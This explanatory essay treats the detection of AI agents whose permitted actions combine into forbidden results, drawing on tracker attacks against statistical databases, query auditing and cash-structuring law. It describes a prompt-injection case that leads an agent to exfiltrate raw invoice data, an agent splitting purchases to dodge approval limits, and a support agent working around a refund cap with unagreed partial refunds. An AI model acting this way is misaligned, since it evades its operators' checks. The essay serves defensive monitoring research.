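# Inference control, anti-structuring law and classification by compilation as precedents for detecting AI agents that combine permitted actions

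## How permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by taking a series of actions through software tools. An agent that reconciles a month of supplier invoices, for example, may search a mailbox, open spreadsheets, write a file and email it to someone. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* similarly describes a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them partly by itself, using tools as needed to reach a goal. An agent's operators, the people or companies that run it, usually restrict it with rules about single actions, such as which tools it may use, how much it may spend at once and whom it may write to. An agent can obey every rule and still bring about a result that its operator forbids, because the result depends on several actions together.

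Before AI agents existed, managers of statistical databases, banks and their regulators, and governments with secrets all had to deal with people who combined permitted actions or information into something forbidden. Their methods and laws are the closest available evidence on how to detect agents that do the same.

### Tool calls and the checks on them

The model at the centre of an agent acts only by sending requests to other software. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a developer gives the model a list of available operations and the form each request must take. The model then outputs a structured request, such as the name of an email tool with a recipient and an attachment. Other software carries out the request and returns the result to the conversation, where the model uses it to choose the next request. This loop repeats until the model stops requesting tools. Each request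 is a tool call, and an agent's actions are its tool calls. An agent's trace is the ordered record of everything it did in one run.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) reports tasks that took anywhere from a handful of steps to thousands, and notes that the same agent may take different steps on two runs of the same task. An operator therefore can't list the possible sequences in advance and approve them one by one.

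The separate software that executes each call can also block it, and many safeguards operate at this point. A per-action check is a rule or model that allows or blocks one action without regard to the others. It is usually a permission list, an approval prompt or a classifier.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its agent for programmers, shows how a permission list works. The operator writes rules that deny a type of call, allow it, or require the software to ask the user. The software checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. When the agent strings several commands together, Claude Code splits the string and skips the prompt only if every part passes by itself. Per-action checks like this assume that the whole is safe if each part is. This assumption has exceptions, and Claude Code catches one of them because its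 developers knew about it and wrote a rule for it. Moving to another folder is harmless, and so is reading the state of a code repository with the program git, but git can run scripts stored in the folder where it starts, so a command that does both triggers a prompt.

An approval prompt describes a pending action to a person, who then approves or rejects it. People are poor at this. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. In a study commissioned by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was arguing for replacing the prompts with its own classifier,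 but the refusal rates are very low. Each command was also dangerous on its own, so testers could recognize the danger without remembering what the agent had done earlier.

A classifier replaces the person with a second AI model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that judges any action the permission list hasn't already allowed. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls, the system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls before it judges the current one, so it doesn't check each action entirely in isolation. But it doesn't read what the tools returned, so it may see the command that copied data into a file without seeing the data. Anthropic accepts this limitation to keep planted instructions away from the classifier.

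A monitor is a system that reads an agent's actions and flags or blocks those it classifies as breaking a policy. It can read one action at a time or the whole trace. A false alarm is a flag on behaviour that complies with the policy.

### Three purchases of $90

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) includes the following example in a wider classification of workflow violations. A company lets an AI agent buy office supplies. No single purchase may exceed $100 without approval, and the total for a day may not exceed $250. In one day the agent makes three purchases of $90, for a total of $270.

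| Purchase | Amount | Within $100 per purchase? | Total for the day | Within $250 per day? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | Yes | $90 | Yes |
| 2 | $90 | Yes | $180 | Yes |
| 3 | $90 | Yes | $270 | No |

If the company checks only individual purchases, all three go through and it spends $20 more than its policy allows.

Kurady and colleagues argue that a better check on individual purchases cannot solve this problem. Suppose the check is a function *f* that takes the amount of one purchase and returns "allow" or "block". It must return the same value for *f*(90) each time. If *f*(90) is "allow", the agent can make all three purchases and break the policy. If *f*(90) is "block", the check also stops the agent on a day when it buys only one item for $90, which complies. The check already determines correctly whether a purchase is over $100, and making *f* more sophisticated wouldn't help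 because its input doesn't include how much the agent has already spent.

A lower cap doesn't fix this either. With a cap of $83 per purchase, three purchases come to at most $249, but four purchases of $63 come to $252. If the number of purchases is unlimited, any cap above zero fails once there are enough of them. The company could also limit the number of purchases, but then something has to count them, which already requires remembering part of the trace.

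A running total works, and it is an ordinary product feature. Circle, a payments company, offers a wallet for agents whose spending policy requires caps per transaction, day, week and month, and it rejects requests that exceed any of them. So the $90 case is easy once someone has set the limit and the total is stored somewhere. Deciding what to include in the total is still hard. When an agent submits an approval that lets another party draw on the wallet, Circle counts the full approved amount, even if the party never draws that much. Its policies also cover only requests that pass through Circle, so they do not stop another party from using an older approval elsewhere. Kurady and colleagues similarly note that if one buyer appears under several accounts or aliases, the monitor adds up the wrong things, and a longer record doesn't help.

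### What the actions add up to

A forbidden combination is a set or sequence of individually permitted actions whose joint result breaks a policy. Several purchases, for example, can together push a quantity past a limit. A combination can also reveal a protected fact or complete a harmful task.

Writers on agents raise leaks more than any other case. *Bounded Agents* (2026) uses an agent that reads a confidential document and then sends an external message, both of which are permitted. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) adds a middle step. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor summary totals only. A vendor's note contains planted instructions that lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is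 permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but sending the file would be a violation because it contains rows copied from the raw invoices, and the user had said at the start to send only summary totals.

Taking away the agent's permission to send email would also stop it from sending the totals. Kaptein and colleagues make this point about access control in general, which blocks a type of action unconditionally, including its legitimate uses. A filter that reads the content of each message can detect a social security number in an email, but it can't detect that the agent wrote the email after reading a restricted file about a pending deal.

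Giving human reviewers the history helps, but they still approve many unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers approve or deny requests from an agent, with 20 people on each of four screen designs. Volunteers shown an ordinary prompt approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests, while those shown the user's original restriction and a full chronological log approved 39 of 120. A reviewer could recognise 80 of these 120 requests as unsafe only by relating them to earlier steps. The screen with the full log showed every fact needed to do this, but the volunteers had to connect the facts themselves, and they approved 29 of the 80.

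Limits on quantities apply to more than money. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that schedules capacity on a 5G network and gradually moves capacity out of the portion reserved for public safety. Each move passes its local check, but eventually the network misses a mandatory recovery time. In the paper's hospital example, an agent brings forward several discharges that are each justified but together violate a standard for how long the hospital must observe its patients. Both cases are illustrations without measurements, but they show that the quantity may be one that nobody thought to total.

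Harmful tasks are harder to handle than either leaks or limits. Here each part of the work is innocent and the finished product is what the operator forbids. Kurady and colleagues cite experiments by Ahad and colleagues in which the subtasks of a plan passed several safety classifiers one by one while the plan as a whole broke security rules. A monitor can't keep a running total of parts that differ in kind, and there may be no protected file whose contents it could follow. It has to judge what the parts are for. (The boundaries between the types are not sharp: an agent that exports a customer list a few names at a time both reveals something protected and exceeds a quantity.)

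### Splitting on purpose and splitting by accident

The same trace can have different causes. A funding proposal on Manifund, a site where people seek money for projects, imagines an agent that splits a $130 purchase into two $65 purchases to avoid a $100 approval threshold. In the $90 example, by contrast, the office may simply have needed three things that cost $90 each. Kurady and colleagues consider only violations that arise this way, through ordinary work, and Lotfi and colleagues stress that neither the network case nor the hospital case involves an attacker. The invoice leak is an intermediate case, because whoever wrote the planted note intended it, but the user and (as far as anyone can tell) the agent did not.

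An agent's actions alone may reveal little about its purpose. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents (2026)* tested a customer-support agent system that could refund at most $500 per call. The operator asked for an immediate refund of $1,200, and the correct response was to pass the request to someone with more authority. In 9 of 60 trials, the system instead issued a partial refund within the limit, which the customer had not agreed to. No refund above $500 went through in any trial. The refund records would look the same whether the system was working around the limit or trying to give the customer as much as it could. The paper's remedy, which doesn't depend on the system's purpose, is a further rule requiring the customer's recorded acceptance or a manager's authorisation before a partial refund.

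Whether someone splits an amount on purpose hardly matters for applying a fixed limit, since $270 exceeds $250 either way, but it matters a great deal for detection. Someone who splits on purpose can study the check and adjust to it, so a pattern that catches accidental splitting may miss deliberate splitting. Where a law or policy forbids only deliberate splitting, a monitor also has to infer motive from actions that many honest users take.

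*Bounded Agents* argues that failures of this kind are a problem of authorisation rather than of the model's alignment, because they remain possible however well the model resists planted instructions. They do seem to remain possible, but a better-behaved agent would produce fewer of them. Kaptein and colleagues make a similar point about written instructions to an agent, which lower the probability of a bad sequence but do not enforce anything.

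### Three precedents

Statistical databases publish totals and averages about groups while keeping individual records confidential, but totals can reveal individual values. For example, a user who learns the combined salary of a department of ten, and then of everyone in it except the head, can subtract to find the head's salary. Inference control consists of methods that stop users from deducing protected values by combining permitted answers. Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* that users could almost always get around a ban on questions about very small groups by asking a suitable set of permitted questions. Many designers had believed that such a ban made a database safe. *Secure Databases (1979)* found the access controls of the day unsuitable because they had "no notion of a history of information already given out", which is also true of the per-purchase check.

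Cash reporting rules deal with quantities that add up across transactions. US banks must report large cash deposits and withdrawals to the Treasury. The threshold was still $10,000 in July 2026, when members of Congress were pressing officials to raise it, according to *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026). A customer could stay below the threshold by making several smaller deposits, and US law addresses this with two separate rules. An aggregation rule treats several cash transactions as one when a bank decides whether a report is due. A second rule prohibits structuring, which means arranging transactions to evade the reporting requirement. Applying the aggregation rule takes arithmetic, while proving structuring takes evidence of purpose, so cash reporting is a direct precedent for distinguishing accidental from deliberate splitting. No agent monitor has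 yet publicly reported operating at the same scale. The 2025 totals were about 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million reports of suspicious activity, according to a letter from lawmakers summarised by the law firm Orrick (2026).

Governments face this problem with their own documents. A delivery timetable, a staff roster and a road plan might each be harmless to publish, but together they might show when a military site is weakly guarded. Officials may classify such a compilation even though every item in it is unclassified. A related argument, the mosaic theory, holds that a government may withhold individually harmless facts because an adversary could piece them together. Both address combinations that reveal a protected fact, but they are also the nearest precedent for harmful tasks made up of permitted actions, because officials must judge, without a formula, what someone could do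 with the combined information. The precedent fits only loosely, since secrecy rules govern what the government releases, whereas an agent may carry out the harmful combination itself.

### Questions for every case

Anyone designing a method for catching combinations has to decide what to count, over what period, for whom, by what test, and how many false alarms to accept. The purchasing policy covers dollars spent in one day for one company, and the test is whether the sum exceeds $250. Even these simple rules leave unclear whether a cancelled order still counts, or which day has the violation if the agent buys two items before midnight and one after.

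"For whom" is hard to settle when a company runs more than one agent. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial firm that must keep its advisory and trading businesses separate and has an agent in each. The advisory agent reads confidential deal data and delegates a task to the trading agent, whose reply may contain related information. Neither agent has broken a rule, and only someone with both traces could find the violation. The period can be a harder problem, since *Local Allow, Global Deny (2026)* proves that no check confined to a single run can detect some violations.

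The test may be a sum, a calculation of what someone could deduce, a finding about purpose, or an expert's judgement. False alarms tend to become more common as the test relies less on arithmetic, and agents produce a very large number of actions to check. Lotfi and colleagues note that one agent may issue thousands of tool calls while a person reviews only a handful of decisions. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured for single actions, 5,000 harmless calls would produce about 20 false alarms. Those calls also form roughly 12.5 million pairs. A monitor that checked each pair separately and wrongly flagged one in a million would raise about 12 more false alarms, not counting any from groups of three.

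## The tracker attack on statistical databases

A database can be a statistical database for some users and an ordinary one for others. Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983), describe a hospital whose doctors can open a patient's full record while its administrators see only summaries. A user limited to summaries selects records by combining conditions with "and", "or" and "not". The database then returns a count of the matching records, called the query set, or a sum over them, such as total salary.

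A table without names can still identify people if its groups are small. *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* (Adam and Wortmann, 1989) cites a 1963 case in which the US Census Bureau reportedly gave the American Medical Association statistics on 188 doctors in Illinois. The bureau had divided the doctors so finely by category, specialty and area that a reader could identify individuals.

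The natural defence is to refuse any query whose query set is too small. Denning and colleagues tested this rule on an invented college with 12 employees:

| Name | Sex | Department | Position | Salary | Political contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | M | Computer science | Professor | $20K | $50 |
| Baker | M | Mathematics | Professor | $15K | $100 |
| Cook | F | Mathematics | Professor | $25K | $200 |
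| Dodd | F | Computer science | Professor | $15K | $50 |
| Engel | M | Statistics | Professor | $18K | $0 |
| Flynn | F | Statistics | Professor | $22K | $150 |
| Grady | M | Computer science | Administrator | $10K | $20 |
| Hayes | M | Mathematics | Professor | $18K | $500 |
| Irons | F | Computer science | Student | $3K | $10 |
| Jones | M | Statistics | Administrator | $20K | $15 |
| Knapp | F | Mathematics | Professor | $25K | $100 |
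| Lord | M | Computer science | Student | $3K | $0 |

Suppose a user knows that Dodd is a female computer science professor and wants to know her salary. If the database doesn't restrict statistical queries, the user can count the female computer science professors, get 1, and then ask for their total salary. That total is Dodd's salary, $15K.

A minimum of two records blocks this route but leaves another one open. The user asks for the total salary of all 12 employees, $194K, and then for the total of everyone who is not a female computer science professor, $179K. Both query sets are large, and the difference is $15K. So the database also has to refuse query sets that leave out too few people. If it holds *n* records and the minimum is *k*, it answers only when between *k* and *n* − *k* records match. Here *n* is 12 and *k* is 2, so it answers for 2 to 10 records and refuses the query about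 the other 11 employees. (Keeping the total for all 12 secret would achieve nothing, as Denning points out in the 1982 textbook *Cryptography and Data Security*, because a user can add the total for men to the total for women.)

### Padding the query

The two-sided rule still fails, because a user can pad a small group with other people and then subtract them. Dodd is one of five women. The women's salaries total $90K, and those of the women who are not computer science professors total $75K. These queries match five and four records, so the database answers both, and the difference is Dodd's $15K. The user can confirm that only one woman is a computer science professor by subtracting the counts, 5 − 4 = 1.

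In general the user splits a description *C* into two parts, *A* and *B*, which here are "female" and "computer science professor". The tracker *T* is the condition "*A* and not *B*". If *q* stands for any count or sum, then

*q*(*C*) = *q*(*A*) − *q*(*T*).

Denning and colleagues credit this individual tracker to Jan Schlorer, who applied it to databases that return only counts. Such databases are not much safer, since the user can test guesses. Four women are not computer science professors. If the user counts the women who either are not computer science professors or earn $25K, the answer is still 4, so Dodd does not earn $25K. With $15K instead, the count rises to 5, so she earns $15K.

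The method works only if the user has a description that fits exactly one person. A user who knows only that Dodd is a woman in computer science gets a count of 2, because Irons is too. The user can learn that one of the two earns $15K, but not which. The user also has to find a new tracker for each target.

### One tracker for the whole database

Denning and colleagues removed this last restriction. Their general tracker is any condition *T* that matches between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* records, which in the example means between 4 and 8. "Male" matches seven, so it qualifies. The user first finds the total for the whole database, *Q* = *q*(*T*) + *q*(not *T*). For salaries this is $104K + $90K = $194K. For any group *C* that is too small to ask about directly,

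*q*(*C*) = *q*(*C* or *T*) + *q*(*C* or not *T*) − *Q*.

Together, the two queries on the right include everyone in *C* twice and everyone else once. Subtracting *Q* removes everyone once, leaving only *C*.

For Dodd, the first query covers everyone who is either a female computer science professor or male. Eight people match, and they earn $119K in total. The second covers everyone who is either a female computer science professor or not male. Only the five women match, and they earn $90K in total. The result is $119K + $90K − $194K = $15K, as before.

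The same tracker works on Lord, the only male student in computer science. The sum is $104K for Lord and the men, and $93K for Lord and the women. Adding these and subtracting the $194K total for everyone leaves Lord's figure, $3K.

The limits of 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* keep the padded queries within the permitted range. *C* has fewer than *k* records and *T* has between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k*, so together they have at least 2*k* and fewer than *n* − *k*. The same reasoning covers "not *T*", which also matches between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* records. A similar formula recovers totals for groups that are too large, and the user never needs more than six queries.

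Conditions like this are easy to find. Denning and colleagues proved that a general tracker must exist if *n* is at least 4*k* and the records fall into at least 2*k* + 1 classes that a query can tell apart. The college needs five classes, and its salaries alone have seven values. A database of 10,000 people with a minimum group size of 100 would need 201 classes, which age, sex and occupation could easily supply. They conclude that almost all databases have a general tracker. They also note the irony that varied records make a database both more useful to researchers and more likely to contain a tracker.

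General trackers are easy to find. Schlorer calculated that if the values in each category are equally common, often more than 99% of the possible query sets are general trackers, so a user could guess one. Values in real categories are less evenly distributed, but in an experiment on a medical database described in Denning's textbook, one or two queries were often enough to find a tracker.

### Tighter size limits

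A database manager could rule out general trackers by raising *k* above *n*/4, because 2*k* is then larger than *n* − 2*k*. But at *n*/4 the database already refuses queries for about half of all possible group sizes, which Denning thought was probably too restrictive for most statistical work.

Setting *k* = 4, so that the college answers only for groups of 4 to 8, doesn't protect Dodd either. A user can find Dodd's political contributions by asking for the total given by the four mathematicians, $900, and then the total given by everyone who is a mathematician or a female computer science professor. The second group adds only Dodd and its total is $950, so Dodd gave $50. Denning and colleagues use this case to illustrate the double tracker, a pair of conditions in which everyone who meets one also meets the other. The full method takes up to seven queries and can recover any refused total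 as long as *k* is no more than *n*/3. Schlorer later found trackers that can work when *k* is close to *n*/2, where the database answers only queries that match about half its records. Denning's textbook concludes that controls on size alone are "doomed to failure".

So a manager who keeps raising *k* eventually makes the database useless without making it secure. Denning and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a conflict between complete secrecy for individuals and exact statistics for any group a user defines. A database can't provide both. Some later systems gave up exactness by adding noise to the answers. Another option is to keep the answers exact and restrict which groups a user may ask about together.

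### Limits on overlap and number

If the college set *k* to 6, every query would have to match exactly six people. Padding would no longer work, because adding Dodd to a group of six makes seven. But a user could still swap one person for another. Adams could ask for the total salary of five colleagues plus himself, and then of the same five plus Dodd. The totals would differ by $5K, and since Adams knows his own salary, he could work out Dodd's.

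Dobkin, Jones and Lipton studied databases of this kind in *Secure Databases*. Each query returns the sum of exactly *k* records, which the user chooses by listing them. Swapping works because the two queries have almost everyone in common, so they added a second restriction, that no two queries may share more than *r* records. They also assumed that the user knows *l* of the values beforehand. They then proved that finding one more value takes at least

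1 + (*k* − (*l* + 1))/*r*

queries.

The proof is a counting argument. To isolate one person's value, the user must add and subtract answers until all the other values cancel, and a value that appears in only one answer can't cancel. The first query covers *k* values. Up to *l* of them may already be known and one may be the target, so at least *k* − (*l* + 1) must appear again in later queries. Each later query can repeat at most *r* of them, so the user needs at least (*k* − (*l* + 1))/*r* further queries.

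With *k* = 100, *r* = 1 and *l* = 0, the minimum is 1 + 99/1 = 100 queries. Other settings give less protection:

| Records that two queries may share (*r*) | Values known beforehand (*l*) | Minimum number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 0 | 11 |
| 10 | 50 | 6 |
| 50 | 0 | 3 |

A user may need more queries than these lower limits. For *r* = 1 and *l* = 0, Dobkin, Jones and Lipton constructed an attack that takes 2*k* − 1 queries, or 199 when *k* is 100, if the database has at least 9,901 records. No number of queries is enough in a database with fewer than 5,050 records, because the first query uses 100 records, the second must bring in at least 99 new ones, the third at least 98, and so on down to 1 for the hundredth, for a total of at least 5,050.

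The attack is easier to see with *k* = 3, when it takes five queries. Applied to the college, it could look like this:

| Query | Total salary |
|---|---|
| Adams, Baker, Cook | $60K |
| Engel, Flynn, Grady | $50K |
| Adams, Engel, Dodd | $53K |
| Baker, Flynn, Dodd | $52K |
| Cook, Grady, Dodd | $50K |

No two of these groups share more than one person. Together, the last three include each person from the first two once and Dodd three times. The last three totals add up to $155K and the first two to $110K, so the difference of $45K is three times Dodd's salary. A manager who allowed only two queries per user would have prevented this, since the attack needs at least three under these settings. Neither limit is enough by itself. Adams needs only two queries if there is no limit on overlap, and a patient user can eventually work out a salary if there is no limit on the number of queries.

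The fifth query is safe for a user who has asked nothing else, but it reveals Dodd's salary to one who has the other four answers. For this reason, Dobkin, Jones and Lipton argued that permission for a query must depend on earlier answers. They contrasted databases with operating systems, which can break a complex operation into accesses to single files and decide on each separately. In their model, each answer adds to the facts the user knows, and security fails when those facts include something the user is not allowed to know.

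Those known facts can also come from outside the database. In one of their examples, a database of nine political donors releases only group totals. The three donors in the sugar industry gave $120,000 in total, and the three in the northeast gave $90,000. Two donors are in both groups, so someone who knows that the first donor, from the northeast, gave $60,000 can work out that the sixth, from the sugar industry, gave $90,000. Even if a database records every answer it gives, it has no record of what its users learned elsewhere.

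### How well the overlap limit works

Later writers thought overlap limits worked poorly in practice. Denning (1978), in *Are statistical databases secure?*, had already listed them among the obvious remedies that users could easily circumvent. According to the 1982 textbook, the database has to compare each new query set with every earlier one. It also can't release totals for both a group and part of that group, such as all men and all male biology students, although most statistical studies need both. Adam and Wortmann add that several users can cooperate while each stays within the limits, and that for typical settings the minimum number of queries for an attack is too low to be a real obstacle. The table above supports this, since someone could type 11 queries in a few minutes.

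The theorem also applies only to sums (and to averages, which are sums divided by a fixed number). Denning's textbook gives a counterexample with medians. Two groups of students have only one member in common, Allen, and no two students in them have the same grade average. If the median of both groups is 3.4, then Allen's average must be 3.4, since nobody else is in both groups. The attack works because the overlap is so small, and it takes only two queries, whereas a user limited to an overlap of one needs at least 100 queries with sums over 100 records.

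Even so, both kinds of limit are in use. Google's Ads Data Hub lets advertisers query data about the people who see their advertisements. Google's *Privacy checks* says the service requires a minimum number of users in every row of a result and compares each result with the customer's previous ones. The developers' version of *Privacy checks* adds that the service can withhold a result that shares a large number of users with an earlier one, while two results of the same size can both go through if their users are different. Google also limits how many times a customer can query the same data, and advises customers to use date ranges that don't overlap. These limits are close to what Dobkin, Jones and Lipton proposed, though customers can choose added noise instead of the comparison with earlier results.

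Minimum group sizes are also still used, but as one control among several. *DPSQL+* (Matsumoto, Takakura and colleagues, 2026) treats them as a governance requirement that noise may not satisfy. It enforces a minimum group size, adds noise, and tracks what earlier answers have revealed.

### From records to an agent's actions

The rule on group size is a per-action check, so even a strict version fails in the same way as the cap on single purchases. Limits on the number and overlap of queries work better because they apply to the whole series. Under the right conditions, these limits can be proven to work, while most monitors of AI agents have no such proof.

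Agents that query databases have brought the original problem back. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems that turn requests in ordinary language into database queries. In some tests, a user asked for a series of permitted totals and combined them. This succeeded in 8% to 44% of attempts on the four open-source systems, 12% on Google's BigQuery and none on Databricks. In other tests, the user stated only a goal, and the agent worked out which permitted queries to combine. This succeeded in 20% to 40% of attempts on the open-source systems, 12% on BigQuery and 4% on Databricks. Each figure comes from 25 attempts, so the 4% is a single success. One of the open-source systems often failed to connect to the database, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean good protection. The paper recommends controls that track what an agent has disclosed over a whole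 session.

The old results apply fairly directly to agents like these. The operator can log which records each query used, compare them with those used in earlier queries, and cap the total number of queries. The cap would have to be strict, because an agent can make 199 queries with much less effort than a person typing them. It would also have to cover all the agents that work for the same user, or they could cooperate as Adam and Wortmann describe.

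Most agent actions aren't sums over records, though, and "overlap" has no agreed meaning for them. The theorem depends on knowing exactly which records went into each answer and how the answers combine. Two emails might share a recipient, a sentence or a fact in different words, and it isn't clear which of these a monitor should count. Two emails with nothing in common might still reveal a secret to someone who reads both. Two changes to a program can be in different files and be dangerous only together. Payments can also break a rule without overlapping. The three $90 purchases that Kurady and colleagues describe could be for different goods from different suppliers, and only a running total would show the violation. For emails and code, an operator can still limit the number of actions, but has no formula for how many are safe.

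## Query auditing and what a refusal reveals

An overlap limit sometimes refuses a query even when nobody could deduce a salary from the answer. Query auditing avoids these unnecessary refusals. Before the database answers, a program called the auditor checks whether the user could calculate a protected value by combining the new answer with earlier ones, and refuses the query if so. Adam and Wortmann list exact answers among the method's advantages and the time and storage it needs among its major drawbacks.

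*A Survey of Query Auditing Techniques for Data Privacy* (Nabar, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes this online form from auditing after the fact, in which someone examines past answers to see whether a user could have learned anything forbidden. Monitors for agents come in the same two forms.

### Sums as equations

The statistics department of the invented college has three members. Engel earns $18K, Flynn $22K and Jones $20K. Engel and Flynn are professors, and Engel and Jones are men. If *e*, *f* and *j* stand for the three salaries in thousands of dollars, each total is an equation:

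| Total requested | Equation | Salaries the user could then work out | Auditor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | *e* + *f* = 40 | None | Answer |
| Men | *e* + *j* = 38 | None | Answer |
| Whole department | *e* + *f* + *j* = 60 | All three | Refuse |

The totals for professors and for men don't determine anyone's salary. If Engel earned $1K more and the other two each earned $1K less, both totals would stay the same. Anyone who also knew the department's total could work out all three salaries, since $60K − $40K leaves $20K for Jones, $60K − $38K leaves $22K for Flynn, and Engel earns the remaining $18K.

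*Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases* (Chin and Ozsoyoglu, 1982) turned this idea into a method called Audit Expert. It keeps a matrix with a column for each person's record and a row for each answered query. An entry is 1 if the query includes that person and 0 if not, so the row for the professors' total is (1, 1, 0) and the row for the men's total is (1, 0, 1). Before allowing a new query, Audit Expert checks whether adding and subtracting multiples of the rows could produce a row with a single 1 and 0s elsewhere. Subtracting the professors' row from the department's row, (1, 1, 1), gives (0, 0, 1), which exposes Jones's salary. The matrix contains no salaries, because the check depends only on who is in each query.

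The matrix also doesn't need a row for every query. If a user could already calculate an answer from earlier ones, the database can release it without adding a row. Shieh and Lin (1999) explain in *Auditing user queries in dynamic statistical databases* that, for this reason, the matrix for a fixed database never needs more rows than the database has records. According to Adam and Wortmann, each new query takes no more than the order of *L*² steps for *L* records. That is about a million steps for 1,000 records and a trillion for a million records, and they considered the method suitable only for small databases. If users may ask only about unbroken ranges of an ordered list, such as everyone aged 30 to 40, each query takes only on the order of *L* steps, provided there are fewer queries than records.

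The order of the queries affects how much a user can learn. Someone who asked for the department's total first would get one answer instead of two, because the auditor would then refuse the totals for professors and for men, each of which leaves out one person. An auditor could try to plan its refusals to release as much harmless information as possible, but Chin and Ozsoyoglu showed that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

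Deleting parts of the query history is risky. Suppose the database has released only the department's total of $60K, and Jones then leaves the college. If the auditor drops Jones's column, (1, 1, 1) becomes (1, 1), which looks like a total for Engel and Flynn. A query for that total now looks like a repeat, so the auditor allows it. The answer is $40K, and the user subtracts it from $60K to get Jones's salary. Shieh and Lin describe this kind of error and the opposite one, in which dropping a column makes a safe value look exposed. Keeping every column is safe, but the matrix grows without limit as people come and go. Shieh and Lin proved that the auditor can drop a departed person's column once everyone connected to that person through earlier queries has left too.

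Even a complete query history leaves two gaps. Audit Expert prevents only the disclosure of individuals' exact values, so it lets a user learn from the totals for professors and for men that Flynn earns exactly $2K more than Jones. It also can't account for what users learn outside the database until a manager finds out and enters that information into the matrix.

### Yes-or-no data

The equations can reveal more when each value is a yes or a no. Shmatikov's university lecture *Query Auditing* gives an example that could describe four patients, W, X, Y and Z, who may or may not have a disease. The database reports one case among W, X and Y, one among Y and Z, and one among X and Z. If the values could be any numbers, these three equations would have infinitely many solutions and would fix none of the values, so Audit Expert would not detect a disclosure. But with yes-or-no values, Z cannot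 be healthy, because X and Y would then both be ill, making two cases among W, X and Y instead of one. So Z is ill, which means that X and Y are healthy and W is ill.

Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan proved that checking whether query answers reveal someone's value is hard in general. *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* (Jonsson and Krokhin, 2008) describes the problem they studied. The auditor has a list of groups and the number of people in each whose value is yes. It must decide whether at least one person has the same value in every assignment of yes and no that fits those numbers. The problem is coNP-complete, so a method that solved every case quickly would prove that P equals NP, which few computer scientists expect. The auditor could try every assignment, but 100 patients have about 10³⁰ of them.

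This result describes the worst case. Many particular sets of counts are easy to check, and so are salary totals if the auditor treats salaries as unrestricted numbers. But combining query types can make the problem hard again. According to Xiong's lecture *Statistical Databases*, no fast method can audit every mixture of sums and maximums unless P equals NP.

An auditor can use a faster, more cautious test, which Shmatikov describes and also credits to Kleinberg and colleagues. It tries to pair each patient with someone who has the opposite diagnosis and appears in exactly the same queries. Swapping the two diagnoses would leave every answer unchanged, so the answers can't reveal either. The test refuses some harmless queries because answers can be safe even without such pairs. It also requires the auditor to look at the real diagnoses before deciding, so its refusals can themselves reveal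 information.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim showed in 2005 that a method for auditing past answers can fail when a database uses it to decide whether to answer new queries, because a refusal can itself reveal information. They published the journal version, *Denials leak information*, in 2013. Machanavajjhala's *Simulatability* (2012) illustrates the result with five values. Suppose they are the bonuses of five employees, in thousands of dollars.

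A user asks for the largest bonus among five employees, and the database answers 10. The user then asks for the largest among the first four. The true answer, 8, would show that the fifth employee got the 10, so the auditor refuses.

But the user can work out why the auditor refused. The largest of the four can't be more than 10. If it were 10, the answer wouldn't reveal any one person's bonus, and the auditor would have had no reason to refuse. So it must be less than 10, which means the fifth employee's bonus is 10. The user has learned the bonus that the auditor was protecting, even though the refusal conceals the 8.

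To learn anything from a refusal, the user needs to know the auditor's rule. Machanavajjhala's lecture opens with Claude Shannon's maxim that "the enemy knows the system", and simulatable auditing, which fixes the leak, also assumes this. The auditor decides whether to refuse using only the queries, including the new one, and the answers it has already given, not the new answer or the underlying data. The user has the same information and could run the same procedure to predict every refusal, so the user learns nothing new from one.

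In the example, a simulatable auditor considers each possible answer before it looks at the bonuses. An answer above 10 is impossible, exactly 10 would be harmless, and anything below 10 would expose the fifth employee's bonus. Because one possible answer would expose a bonus, the auditor refuses whatever the true answer is.

The drawback is that it also refuses when the true answer would be harmless. In this example, that happens whenever one of the first four employees has the top bonus of 10. If each of the five is equally likely to have it, this is the case four times out of five.

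Suppose a user learns that three values add up to 15 and then asks for the largest. The answer would expose the values only if all three are 5. An auditor that looks at the data refuses only in that case, so its refusal reveals all three. A simulatable auditor, as Xiong notes, always refuses to give the maximum after the sum, even though three equal values would usually be a rare coincidence.

Simulatable auditing does not work for exact counts of yes-or-no values. Everyone in a group might have the disease, and the count would then reveal every diagnosis in it. An auditor cannot rule this out without looking at the data, so it must refuse every count, including the first. Kenthapadi and colleagues also proposed a less absolute standard, under which an answer must not much change the probability that a value lies in any small range, and showed how to audit sums by it.

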